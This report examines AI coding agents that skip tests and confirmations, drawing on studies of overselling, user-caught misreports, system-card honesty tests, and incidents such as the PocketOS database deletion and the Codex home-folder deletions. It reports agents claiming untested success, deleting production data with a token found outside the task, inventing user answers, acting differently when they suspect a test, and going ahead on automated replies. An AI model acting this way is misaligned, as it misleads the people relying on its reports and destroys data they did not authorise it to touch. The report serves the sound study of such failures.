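# AI agents that skip verification and confirmation steps to save effort

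## What verification and confirmation steps are, and what counts as skipping one

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. People use agents to write and repair programs, sort files, book travel and pay invoices. Such work normally includes checks, such as running the tests before calling a program change finished or asking before throwing anything away. Agents sometimes skip these checks, and some then report that the work is done and tested when they have run no tests. One explanation is that checks take effort, in the form of computation, tool calls and time, and that training has taught the models to save effort. But an agent may also skip a check because it lost track of the instruction or because the rule did not fit the job. To tell these cases apart, we need definitions precise enough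 to apply to the record of a real session.

### One task through the agent loop

*Loop engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a like button. Suppose the button belongs on the photo pages of a small website.

The model only produces text, in short units called tokens. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, limits and instructions, and runs its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries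 the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds of calls, until the model replies with a message and control returns to the user. The transcript is the full record of messages, tool calls, outputs and any visible reasoning.

For the like button, a careful run might look like this:

1. The model requests the source file of the photo page, and the harness returns its text.
2. The model drafts the new code in its reasoning. One click should add a like, and a second click by the same person should remove it. A self-check belongs here: the model traces two clicks through the draft to see whether the count returns to its starting value.
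3. The model writes the code into the file.
4. The likes need a place in the site's live database. The model finds a column named "likes" there, full of data from some older feature and without a backup. Deleting it would be the quickest way forward. A confirmation step belongs here: the agent asks the user to approve the deletion before carrying it out.
5. The user answers, and the model changes the database accordingly.
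6. A test belongs here. The model requests a run of the site's test suite, a set of small programs that exercise the site and list whatever fails. A failure sends it back to the code.
7. The model sends its final report: the button is in place and the tests pass.

The self-check and the test are both verification steps, which an agent takes to find out whether its work is correct. The agent takes the confirmation step to find out whether the user wants the action, since it may be right about how to delete a column and still not know whether the user wants it deleted.

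An agent pauses for approval either because the model chooses to end its turn with a question, which Bolin notes it can do, or because the harness imposes the pause. In *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, the "manual" setting makes the agent ask before every file edit and shell command. In the "auto" setting, a classifier, which is a separate automatic reviewer, checks most actions and blocks the risky ones without consulting the user. Claude Code also copies each file before editing it so that the user can rewind, but it cannot do this for databases, deployments and other remote systems. Deleting the old column is therefore irreversible, meaning that the user cannot undo it or can do so only with great difficulty, while the edit to the photo page is reversible.

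Anthropic describes the agent loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and its example of a bug fix ends with rerunning the tests. But the model chooses the steps, and Anthropic says an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. So unless the harness or the user intervenes, the model that did the work also decides how much to check it, and a user who reads only the final report cannot tell whether the model reran the tests.

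### The three skips and their limits

An agent skips a verification or confirmation step when it could have taken the step but didn't, and the step was required or plainly expected. In the like-button task, an agent could skip three such steps.

The agent can skip the test and go straight from the database change to the final report. If it still reports that the tests pass, that is also an unsupported success report, meaning a claim that work is finished, working or tested when the transcript contains no evidence for it.

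The agent can skip confirmation by deleting the old column without asking the user. This counts as a skip even if the deletion turns out to be harmless, because the agent did not know it would be when it acted.

The agent can also skip the self-check, writing the draft into the file without tracing the second click. Of the three skipped steps, this is the hardest to establish from outside. A test run leaves a command and an output in the transcript, but a self-check appears only in the model's reasoning, which the user may not see in full. In the session that Bolin prints, OpenAI's server returns the reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block.

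A "required" step is easy to identify because it is written down, whether by the user, in the project's instruction file or by the company that runs the agent. Deciding whether a step is "plainly expected" takes judgement. In a since-replaced version of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an agent that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and wrongly deletes all the files. OpenAI instructed the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask where appropriate. Permission given in advance does not always remove the need to check. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news report on the October 2026 version, describes an agent with standing approval to pay a supplier's recurring invoices below 5,000 dollars, which must still stop in a case that involves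 the bank details. By contrast, nobody expects an agent to do a full test run after correcting a spelling mistake in a comment.

Some failures look like skipped steps but need separate treatment. An agent might run a test suite, get 41 passes and one failure, and report that everything passed. It took the verification step but misread the result. The user is as badly misinformed as if the agent had skipped the tests, but a rule requiring it to run them would not have helped. Sometimes the fault lies in the harness, the software around the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a coding agent that leaves a bug in place because its harness does not show it all the error messages.

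An agent may also lack the means to check. If it has no browser, it cannot look at the button on the page, so not looking doesn't count as skipping a step. It can accurately report "I could not view the page", but if it writes "the button displays correctly", it has made an unsupported success report without skipping a check. Skipped checks and unsupported success reports can therefore occur separately, and a count of one is a poor estimate of the other.

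If an agent has a test suite, doesn't run it, and says so in its report, it has still skipped a step it should have taken. But the user knows what wasn't checked and can run the tests before relying on the work. Disclosure helps much less when the agent skipped a confirmation, such as asking before deleting a database column, because the column is gone by the time the user reads about it.

### How training makes a behaviour more frequent

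Developers shape the habits of these models partly through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. The model attempts a task many times, and the attempts differ because each token is chosen partly by chance. A program, a person or another model scores each attempt, and this score is the reward. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, so that the choices made in high-scoring attempts become more probable and those made in low-scoring attempts less so. If a model goes straight from the last edit to the final report in 20 of 100 attempts, and those attempts score better on average than the others, the share might be 22 after one adjustment and 60 after many. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the procedure strengthens whatever the high-scoring attempts had in common, including things the scorer never looked at. Ezell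 and colleagues list such accidents among the possible causes of incidents with agents; for instance, users can train a model to flatter by giving good marks to agreeable answers. Whether skipping a check scores better depends on how the reward is calculated.

### Slips and violations

When someone skips a step, researchers who study accidents at work first ask whether the person meant to. The British safety regulator HSE defines an error as an unintended action or decision, and a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure. It adds that most violations are well-meaning and come from a wish to get the job done efficiently.

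In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) distinguishes slips and lapses, where an action does not go as planned (such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step), from mistakes, where the plan itself was inadequate. Reason says omitted steps are the most common error because a step can be missed at so many points. A person may disregard it while planning, forget it before it is due, leave it out while carrying out the plan, or fail to notice the gap when checking progress.

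Agents also make slips and lapses. Running a test command in the wrong folder, where there are no tests, is a slip. Lapses happen in long sessions, when the conversation outgrows the amount of text the model can take in and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost in the process. If a user began with "ask me before you touch the database", the agent could delete a column hours later without asking, only because the summary left that instruction out. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember instructions produced a model that stayed within bounds for longer.

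Reason's companion chapter, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* (2008), covers violations, in which a person intends to break a rule but does not intend the harm that occasionally follows. Reason distinguishes several types, three of which are useful here.

Routine violations are corner-cutting, or taking the path of least effort between two points in a task. Reason compares them to the muddy tracks people make across a park when they ignore the planned paths. They are more likely when procedures are clumsy, violations are rarely punished, and compliance is rarely rewarded. Each violation that succeeds also makes the next more likely, and reinforcement learning does something close to this to a model by calculation. An agent commits a routine violation when it is told to run the full tests, acknowledges this instruction in its reasoning, and then submits its report without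 running them because it considers a like button a small change.

In Reason's vocabulary, a check left out to save effort is a routine violation, not an optimizing one. He uses "optimizing" for violations that serve a goal outside the task, typically excitement, as when a driver speeds for enjoyment or a mariner steers close to another ship to relieve a dull voyage. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* (Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft, 2018) applies the term more broadly, to any attempt to improve the work situation, including tests of limits that seem too restrictive. Thrill-seeking has no obvious counterpart in an agent, so the nearest example fits only the broader sense: an agent told to add a like button and seek approval for anything further also rewrites the comment section in a neater style without asking. The rewrite takes extra effort rather than saving it.

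A situational violation occurs when a worker cannot do the job without breaking a rule. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together, but some couplings were too short to fasten except while the buffers were compressed. Shunters therefore stood between the wagons, and Reason records that an unacceptable number died each year. An AI agent can face the same conflict on an overnight run if its task requires deleting a database column and the user, who must approve database changes, is asleep. If the agent deletes the column anyway, it commits a situational violation. It also skips a confirmation step, because it could have asked for approval, ended its turn and left the task unfinished until morning.

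The difference between routine and situational violations is a matter of degree. *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, a study of construction crews, separates the two by whether workflow constraints are the main cause. Reason points out that people who first break a rule out of necessity often find it easier to work that way and continue. Jones and colleagues interviewed 24 community pharmacy staff and collected 31 violations, of which they classed 14 as routine, eight as situational, four as optimizing and five as exceptional, Reason's term for violations in rare or emergency circumstances. The situational group includes incomplete accuracy checks on medicines under heavy workload. One pharmacist, under pressure from patients at the counter, held up a box and asked the patient whether they had taken this before. The patient said yes, but the tablets were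 500 milligrams instead of 850. The pharmacist had replaced the proper check with a weaker one, much as an agent may reread its own code instead of running the tests.

Applied to a model, "deliberate" describes what the transcript shows and assumes no human motive such as boredom or impatience. Ezell and colleagues, who adapt methods from human-factors research to agents, likewise use their categories of error to refer to observable flaws in output or behaviour, without implying a human-like mental state. On this reading, an agent commits a violation when the rule was in the text the model received, the required step was available, and the model's reasoning or actions bypassed it. If the rule was no longer in that text, or the model planned the check but never reached it, the skip is a lapse.

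An agent's visible reasoning sometimes shows which type of skip occurred. Ezell and colleagues cite a test of an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which check a program's individual parts. They also caution that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Even with people, according to HSE, investigators often misclassify mistakes caused by poor training as violations, and some cases fit no single category. If a transcript shows no test run and gives no reason for the omission, a reader can tell that the agent skipped the step but not which type of skip it was.

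## Success reported without running the tests

Suppose the agent in the like-button task ends its session with this message: "The like button is on the photo pages. The database stores each like, a second click removes it, and all tests pass." To find out whether the agent ran any tests, someone has to check the transcript.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by a research group that examines how AI systems behave, includes detailed instructions for making this comparison. The reader lists every claim the agent made about what it did, what works and what it checked. For each claim, the reader looks for the action that would support it, then compares the output of that action with the claim. For the like button, the result might look like this:

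| Claim | What would support it | What the transcript contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button is on the photo pages | An edit to the page's source file | The edit, with no error | Supported |
| A second click removes the like | Two clicks, real or simulated | Two simulated clicks; the count goes to 1 and back to 0 | Supported |
| The database stores each like | A click, then a look at the stored value | A click, then a database error | Contradicted |
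| All tests pass | A test run after the last edit, with no failures | No test run | Unsupported |

The last row needs no failing test. The tests might well have passed, but the agent had no grounds for saying that they did.

Claims that tests passed also appear outside the agent's final message, in commit messages, which are notes saved with each change to the code, and in pull requests, which propose merging a change into the shared version. Either may contain a ticked box beside "unit tests pass". An agent may start a long test run in the background and later receive a notice that it finished with exit code 0, which usually means the program ended without an error. If the agent never opened the output, Transluce does not treat the notice as proof that the agent saw the results.

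Under the instructions, predictions worded as predictions and plain enthusiasm do not count against the agent. A caveat clears the agent if it names the specific gap, so "I couldn't test this in a browser" is enough for an unviewed page, but a general invitation to report problems does not excuse an unrun test suite. A false claim still counts even if the agent corrects it three messages later.

In one of Transluce's sample sessions, an agent reported its test results accurately. A user had asked it to restore missing entries in a configuration file, correct a version number and run the tests. The agent reported that 256 tests had passed and that the run had left out eight integration tests, which check how parts of a program work together. Both numbers matched the tool output.

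Transluce calls the inaccurate reports "overselling" and describes three kinds.

An agent can report something as verified when it has only inferred it. In one session, a user complained that a link called "Memories" was missing from a website's dashboard. The agent discovered that the new code had never gone live and published it. It then created a memory and got a record back, and ran a search and got results. When it requested the dashboard, the server redirected it to the sign-in page. The agent understood the redirect correctly, but its summary still listed the link under "Verified working". It had good reason to expect the link to be there, since it had written the link into the page layout and the new version was live, but it had not seen the page and could not without signing in. Transluce counts this as overselling, but as a borderline case rather than a severe one, because the user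 could check the claim by glancing at the sidebar.

An agent can also run a command that fails or times out, then write a summary that mentions only success. Or it can claim a file change or a test run that never happened. In one example from Transluce, the agent invented a user's answers to its questions.

Only some of these reports involve a skipped check, and Transluce gives a single rate for all three kinds, so its figures cannot show how often agents skip tests.

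### How often agents oversell

Transluce applied these instructions to about 8,600 real sessions, drawn from its own use of coding agents and from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers agreed to share. The researchers also measured "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or bypasses a review of its work without the user's permission.

There were too many transcripts for people to read closely, so a language model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether each session contained overselling, whether that decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. The researchers had another model, Claude Fable, draft the judge's instructions from an informal description of overselling, some annotated transcripts, and finished instructions for unrelated behaviours. They revised the draft by hand and tested it on 100 randomly chosen sessions. They then inspected cases marked severe,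 compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves, and rewrote the instructions where the judge had gone wrong.

After several rounds, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol challenge every case marked severe. The model wrote the best argument it could that the agent had not oversold its work, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and adjusted the instructions again.

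A case is severe if the agent's conduct is flagrant or its consequences are serious. Flagrant conduct includes reporting success after reading a failing test, or making up a test result. Serious consequences include untested code going live after a false assurance, or a report that hides a permanent deletion. An honest misreading of a test summary is not severe, and if the transcript leaves doubt, the judge has to answer no.

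In SWE-chat, the judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions and severe overselling in 1.8% (about 86 sessions). In Transluce's own 3,627 sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. Transluce's conclusion presents the 1.8% as a share of all the sessions it studied, but in its charts the figure applies only to SWE-chat. The severe rate across both collections is roughly 1%.

The rates in the two collections differ sixfold, so neither can be taken as the rate for coding agents in general. Researchers who study agents may give them different work, or clearer instructions, than the developers in SWE-chat do. The study does not separate these possibilities.

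The severe rate is the more reliable of the two SWE-chat figures, because the researchers concentrated on removing false alarms from it and a second model challenged every case. The 34.7% comes from the judge alone and includes borderline cases such as the dashboard link. It may also miss some cases. Transluce found it hard to catch agents that mislead by leaving something out, because that requires checking the entire transcript, and it chose not to measure laziness for similar reasons. If an agent skips the tests and writes only "I added the like button", it has made no false claim, so the study does not record the skip.

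Transluce also broke down the SWE-chat sessions by model. All the models are Claude models. Haiku is the smallest line, Sonnet the middle one and Opus the largest.

| Model | Sessions | Share with overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 37 | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 54.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 487 | 39.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 166 | 34.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3,741 | 34.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46 | 17.4% |

Larger and newer models may oversell less, but these numbers are not enough to show it, because different developers used the models for different tasks. Suppose two models behave identically, each overselling in 10% of easy sessions and 50% of hard ones. If 80% of the first model's sessions are hard, it will oversell in 42% of its sessions overall. If only 20% of the second model's sessions are hard, its rate will be 18%. Some of the groups are also tiny. The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from 46 sessions,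 eight of them oversold, so one or two unusual users could easily have shifted it. Transluce says that a fair comparison would require running the same tasks again with each model.

### Misreports that users caught

Another way to find false reports is to look for users who complain about them. Tang, Chen and colleagues took this approach in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (May 2026), using 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. SWE-chat was the source of 5,785 sessions, and the rest came from developers who had published their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory. The researchers looked for "misalignment", their term for a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects.

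GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and wrote a record of every breakdown, with quotations from the conversation. In a second pass, the same model threw out records that the quotations did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two human experts then examined 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% to be genuine.

In more than a third of the rejected records, the model had marked an action as not done when the agent could have done it without the chat log showing it. A missing test run is good evidence that the agent skipped the tests only if the log captures every tool call, and an exported chat history may omit some.

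GPT-5.4 also sorted the episodes by what had gone wrong, and matched the experts' labels 84% of the time on a sample of 100. An episode could have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| It misreported the state of its own work | 22.58% |
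| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| It misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| It got a command or tool call wrong | 2.87% |

Most of the misreports are premature claims of success. In one session, a developer asked an agent to verify a numbered task again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were complete and that it had reviewed the documentation and code and carried out "executable verification". The developer then tried to add an IP address and got a database error because a column the feature needed was missing.

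This example also shows a weakness of the method. The complaint proves that the agent's conclusion was wrong, but not that the agent skipped a check, since it may have run checks that never touched the missing column. Tang and colleagues list the cause of this episode as undetermined, as they do for about half of the misreports. In 27.56% of the misreports, the agent had also violated an explicit constraint, for instance by claiming to have met a developer's condition when the required item was visibly missing.

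Across breakdowns of all kinds, 90.50% of episodes did no damage beyond wasted effort and lost trust. Only 9.33% reached a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself unprompted. The developer was usually the one who discovered the problem in these episodes, partly because the method would rarely capture an error that an agent caught before the developer objected.

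Between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns per user message fell, while the share of breakdowns that involved misreports rose. That share can rise even when misreports become less frequent. For example, suppose developers object 100 times per 1,000 messages, and 20 of those objections concern misreports. If a year later they object 60 times per 1,000 messages, 15 of them about misreports, the share has risen from 20% to 25%. The rising share therefore shows that misreports declined more slowly than other breakdowns, or did not decline at all.

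Even the rise in the share of misreports is somewhat uncertain, because some of it could come from a change in how people use agents. Tang and colleagues separated agents built into a code editor from those that run on the command line, where people tend to hand over larger jobs. Misreports made up 20.36% of episodes in editors and 26.66% on the command line, and command-line sessions became more common late in the period. The share of misreports still rose within each group, but the increases were not statistically significant.

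### Why 1.8% and 22.58% are not rival estimates

The two studies draw partly on the same SWE-chat data, but they measure different things, and one headline figure is more than twelve times the other. Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues found misreports in 22.58% of breakdowns, which are cases where something went wrong and the developer objected. Their calculation excludes sessions in which nothing went wrong.

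The 22.58% amounts to about 3,640 episodes. If each had occurred in a different session, misreports that drew an objection would have affected about 17.7% of the 20,574 sessions. The true share is lower if some sessions had more than one, as long sessions probably did.

That ceiling is closer in meaning to Transluce's 34.7%, which includes mild cases, than to the 1.8%. But the studies also detect different things. If an agent claims that the tests pass without running them, and the user believes it, Transluce's judge can count the session while Tang and colleagues have no objection to record. If an agent runs every test, accurately reports that they pass and declares the feature finished, and the user then finds a bug, the user's objection may produce an episode even though the agent had evidence for its claim. If users miss many unsupported reports, that would explain Transluce's higher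 rate, but a strict judge and a different mix of sessions could also produce it.

### One expert's experience with hard tasks

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described from experience how a misleading report develops over a long task, which counts like these barely show. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on large research tasks with loosely defined goals.

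On such tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then said it had finished. Its reports tended to list many accomplishments, sometimes with tick marks, and to play down or omit the gaps. It usually skipped the trickier parts, where it was hard to see at a glance whether the work was complete. Greenblatt also reports, with less confidence, that the agents avoided end-to-end tests, which run a whole program much as a user would, even when explicitly asked for them. They preferred narrow tests of individual parts, which they could be fairly sure would pass.

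In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for a slow operation. Greenblatt also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The agent wrote a plan to convert the program and test the changes. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the program's functions, but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did not test the new code.

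The existing tests still passed because they exercised the old code, which the agent had not changed. Matching claims to actions can mislead a reader in a case like this. "All existing tests pass" would have been true, and a reader could have found a test run to support it, but that run would not have tested the new functions. A reader also has to check whether the tests ran the code that the claim is about.

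The agent's report called the result an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility, which made an unfinished conversion sound like a design decision. When Greenblatt asked how the program worked, the agent did not mention what was missing. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. Greenblatt then told it to remove the old versions and make everything use the new ones. The agent did only part of this and again did not mention what was left.

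Greenblatt also found that when agents were asked directly whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted at once that they had not. Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers, received errors showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done. When asked later, the agent acknowledged the failure. In these cases the accurate information was in the agent's transcript when it wrote the misleading report, so losing track of its work does not fully explain the problem.

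This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt acknowledges that it is unusual. The tasks were often very difficult and hard to check, and the agents worked for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects these problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. In many of the examples, Greenblatt could not tell to what extent the agent lacked the skill to do better. Anthropic has released several newer models since, and Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year.

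### What the developers measure

AI companies test for false reports before they release a model, and publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test in which a model summarises a coding session where tests fail and some features remain unbuilt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

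That is a large improvement, and the design avoids some of the difficulties in Transluce's study because the testers know in advance what a truthful summary must mention and can give every model the same session. Anthropic reports a similar change in its card for Opus 4.8, saying the model is much less likely than any earlier one to fail to report flawed code.

The percentages from Anthropic's test are not comparable with rates from everyday use, because every test session contains failures that the model could leave out, whereas many ordinary sessions go well. Sonnet 4.6 oversold in 65.2% of sessions in the test and 39.6% of its SWE-chat sessions. The test also measures only whether a model reports failures that are already in the session. A model could do this reliably and still neglect to run the tests that would have revealed failures.

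Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that the two do not always go together. The *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the same system card's review of the model's failures in day-to-day work inside the company, which covered 886 real sessions. The recurring patterns included skipping verification steps that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. The number of sessions alone does not show how often either happened, but both appeared in a model from the same release as Fable 5, whose figure was 4.6%.

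OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it works as an agent. Honest reporting is a separate matter, since an agent could refuse every harmful request and still claim to have run tests it never ran.

Honesty has not improved with every release. Anthropic found its later model Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed an operator's instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, and its sibling Fable 5.2 more often said they suspected a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. For example, a model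 that suspects a test may summarise a failed session more carefully than it would for a user.

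## Irreversible actions taken without asking the user

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live data of PocketOS without asking anyone. PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records.

### The PocketOS deletion

The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane describes these steps:

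1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes away from customers.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, which usually means that a key or password differs from the one a service expects.
3. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
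4. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program log in. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains.
5. It sent Railway a single request containing the token, a delete instruction and the volume's identifier. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.
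6. The volume held the production database, the live one that the rental firms relied on. Railway's backups of the volume disappeared along with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild three months of bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reproduced the message in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

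Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, agrees on the main events. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, although nobody had told it to delete a database. The published accounts differ on some other details.

Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, while Techzine, a technology news site, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. Techzine's account matches the situation on the Saturday, so it was probably written before the data was recovered.

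Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that Railway kept the backups inside the volume and that the deletion destroyed them. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. On either account, the deletion was irreversible for PocketOS, which could not restore the recent data until Railway intervened.

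Crane also complains that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower ones, down to a single environment of a single project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account. Both can be partly right, because Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, whereas Railway's narrower tokens mainly limit where they work. A token restricted to staging could still delete volumes, but it should not have been able to reach the one that was deleted.

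### What the agent skipped and what Railway allowed

The agent did not verify whether the volume served production as well as staging. It could have read Railway's documentation or looked for where the volume belonged in the project. It also did not ask for confirmation, though it could have ended its turn by telling Crane about the mismatch and asking what to do.

It is less clear than Crane suggests whether a written rule required the agent to ask the user. The agent later quoted a standing instruction that forbade destructive commands in git, a program that stores the history of a project's files, unless the user explicitly requested them. A request to delete cloud storage is not a git command, but an agent that needs permission to overwrite a project's history should plainly expect to need it before deleting a storage volume.

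Railway's system made these omissions much more damaging. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but they could not undo one that a program requested directly. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since extended the 48 hours to direct requests and also delayed the deletion of backups. If these changes had been in place in April, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, even though the agent had skipped the same steps.

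Some critics blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. *Gone in 9 seconds*, published by Information Age, quotes Crane replying that the company had not given the agent access and that the agent had found it. This is a fair description of how the agent got the token, but PocketOS had left the token in a file the agent could read. Crane says the company would never have stored it there if it had known what the token could do.

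### Why the confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it should have asked first. It added that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as a written confession.

The list of omissions is useful because anyone with the full transcript can check it, for example by looking for whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion. The explanation that it "guessed" is much weaker evidence, because the model wrote it after being told of the damage and asked to account for it. A language model can produce a plausible reason for its own earlier action just as it could for a stranger's, and that reason may have played no part in the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production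 database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

Any reasoning the model wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence, though not conclusive. Crane's post includes the request and the confession but none of that reasoning, so readers cannot tell whether the agent mistook the volume for a staging one or had doubts and went ahead anyway. The agent also did not mention saving effort in its confession. Searching the files for a token took more steps than asking Crane a question, but asking would have left the task unfinished until Crane replied.

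### The deleted home folders

In July 2026, several people lost files to GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's Codex. One was Matt Shumer, an AI investor whose case appears in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1671*. Shumer was using a mode in which Codex works with little supervision. During a cleanup task, a sub-agent (a helper the main agent starts for part of a job) ran a command to delete his entire home folder. The command deleted most of the files before he stopped it.

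Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained the most common cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). On a Mac, the HOME setting holds the location of the user's personal folder. The model tried to point this setting to a temporary folder, then deleted the real personal folder by mistake. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access to the computer without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines an agent's commands to a limited area.

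Displaying the exact folder before deleting it would have exposed the error, but asking the user might not have. If the agent had asked "May I delete the temporary folder?", most users would have said yes, and the faulty command would still have deleted the home folder. At PocketOS, by contrast, a question that mentioned deleting a volume would probably have prevented the deletion, because Crane did not want to delete one. A confirmation protects the user only if the question accurately describes what the command will do, so the agent may have to check this before asking.

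OpenAI later changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relies on a report by The Decoder.

### How rare such damage is

Incidents become news partly because they are unusual. In 20,574 logged sessions, Tang and colleagues found 16,118 breakdowns that developers objected to, and rated the damage from each. Of these breakdowns, 1,361 damaged the project or its surroundings in ways that were easy to reverse, and only 11 (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. Even if each of the 11 occurred in a different session, that is about one session in 1,870.

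In most of the 11 irreversible cases, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was authorised to do. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's git history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work. A third downgraded core software packages on a system for training models. Five of the 11 cases affected something outside the project, such as an online service, compared with only about 3% of the easily reversed cases.

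The percentage makes the count look more certain than it is. The language model that rated the damage agreed with human experts on only 64% of a sample, the lowest agreement for any of the study's labels. With so few cases, a handful of wrong ratings could double or halve the figure. The sessions also come from developers who publish their logs, some of whom may have had no live customer data that the agent could access.

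A rate of one case in 1,870 sessions can still matter to heavy users, since a team that ran 50 sessions a day would expect a case about every five weeks. Tang and colleagues warn against crediting the agents for the low rate, because developers who watched the work often dealt with problems before they spread. On the command line, 7.82% of damaging episodes affected external systems, compared with 1.60% in code editors.

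### Asking without getting an answer

An agent can ask a question and then act as if the user had answered it. Transluce describes a session in which a user ran a planning routine that was meant to interview them and record their answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The agent used the question tool sixteen times, but the tool was broken and each time returned only a line saying that the user had answered, without the answer itself.

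After each empty reply, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had chosen a specific option, such as "Keep both versions" or "Existing footer". It saved these choices to the project and presented a summary of a dozen decisions. The user, who had not seen any questions, asked where the answers had come from. The agent acknowledged that it had made them all up.

Transluce rated the case severe because the agent had invented the record. The practical harm was small, since the file was only documentation on a side branch and was easy to remove once the user objected. The harness was partly at fault because it reported answers that did not exist, but the agent could have told the user that the replies were blank. The transcript contains sixteen confirmation steps, so a reader who only counted them might conclude that the agent was unusually careful.

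OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related problem found by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult, simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access and could attack systems outside its assignment. Astra tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions 81% of the time. But 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning.

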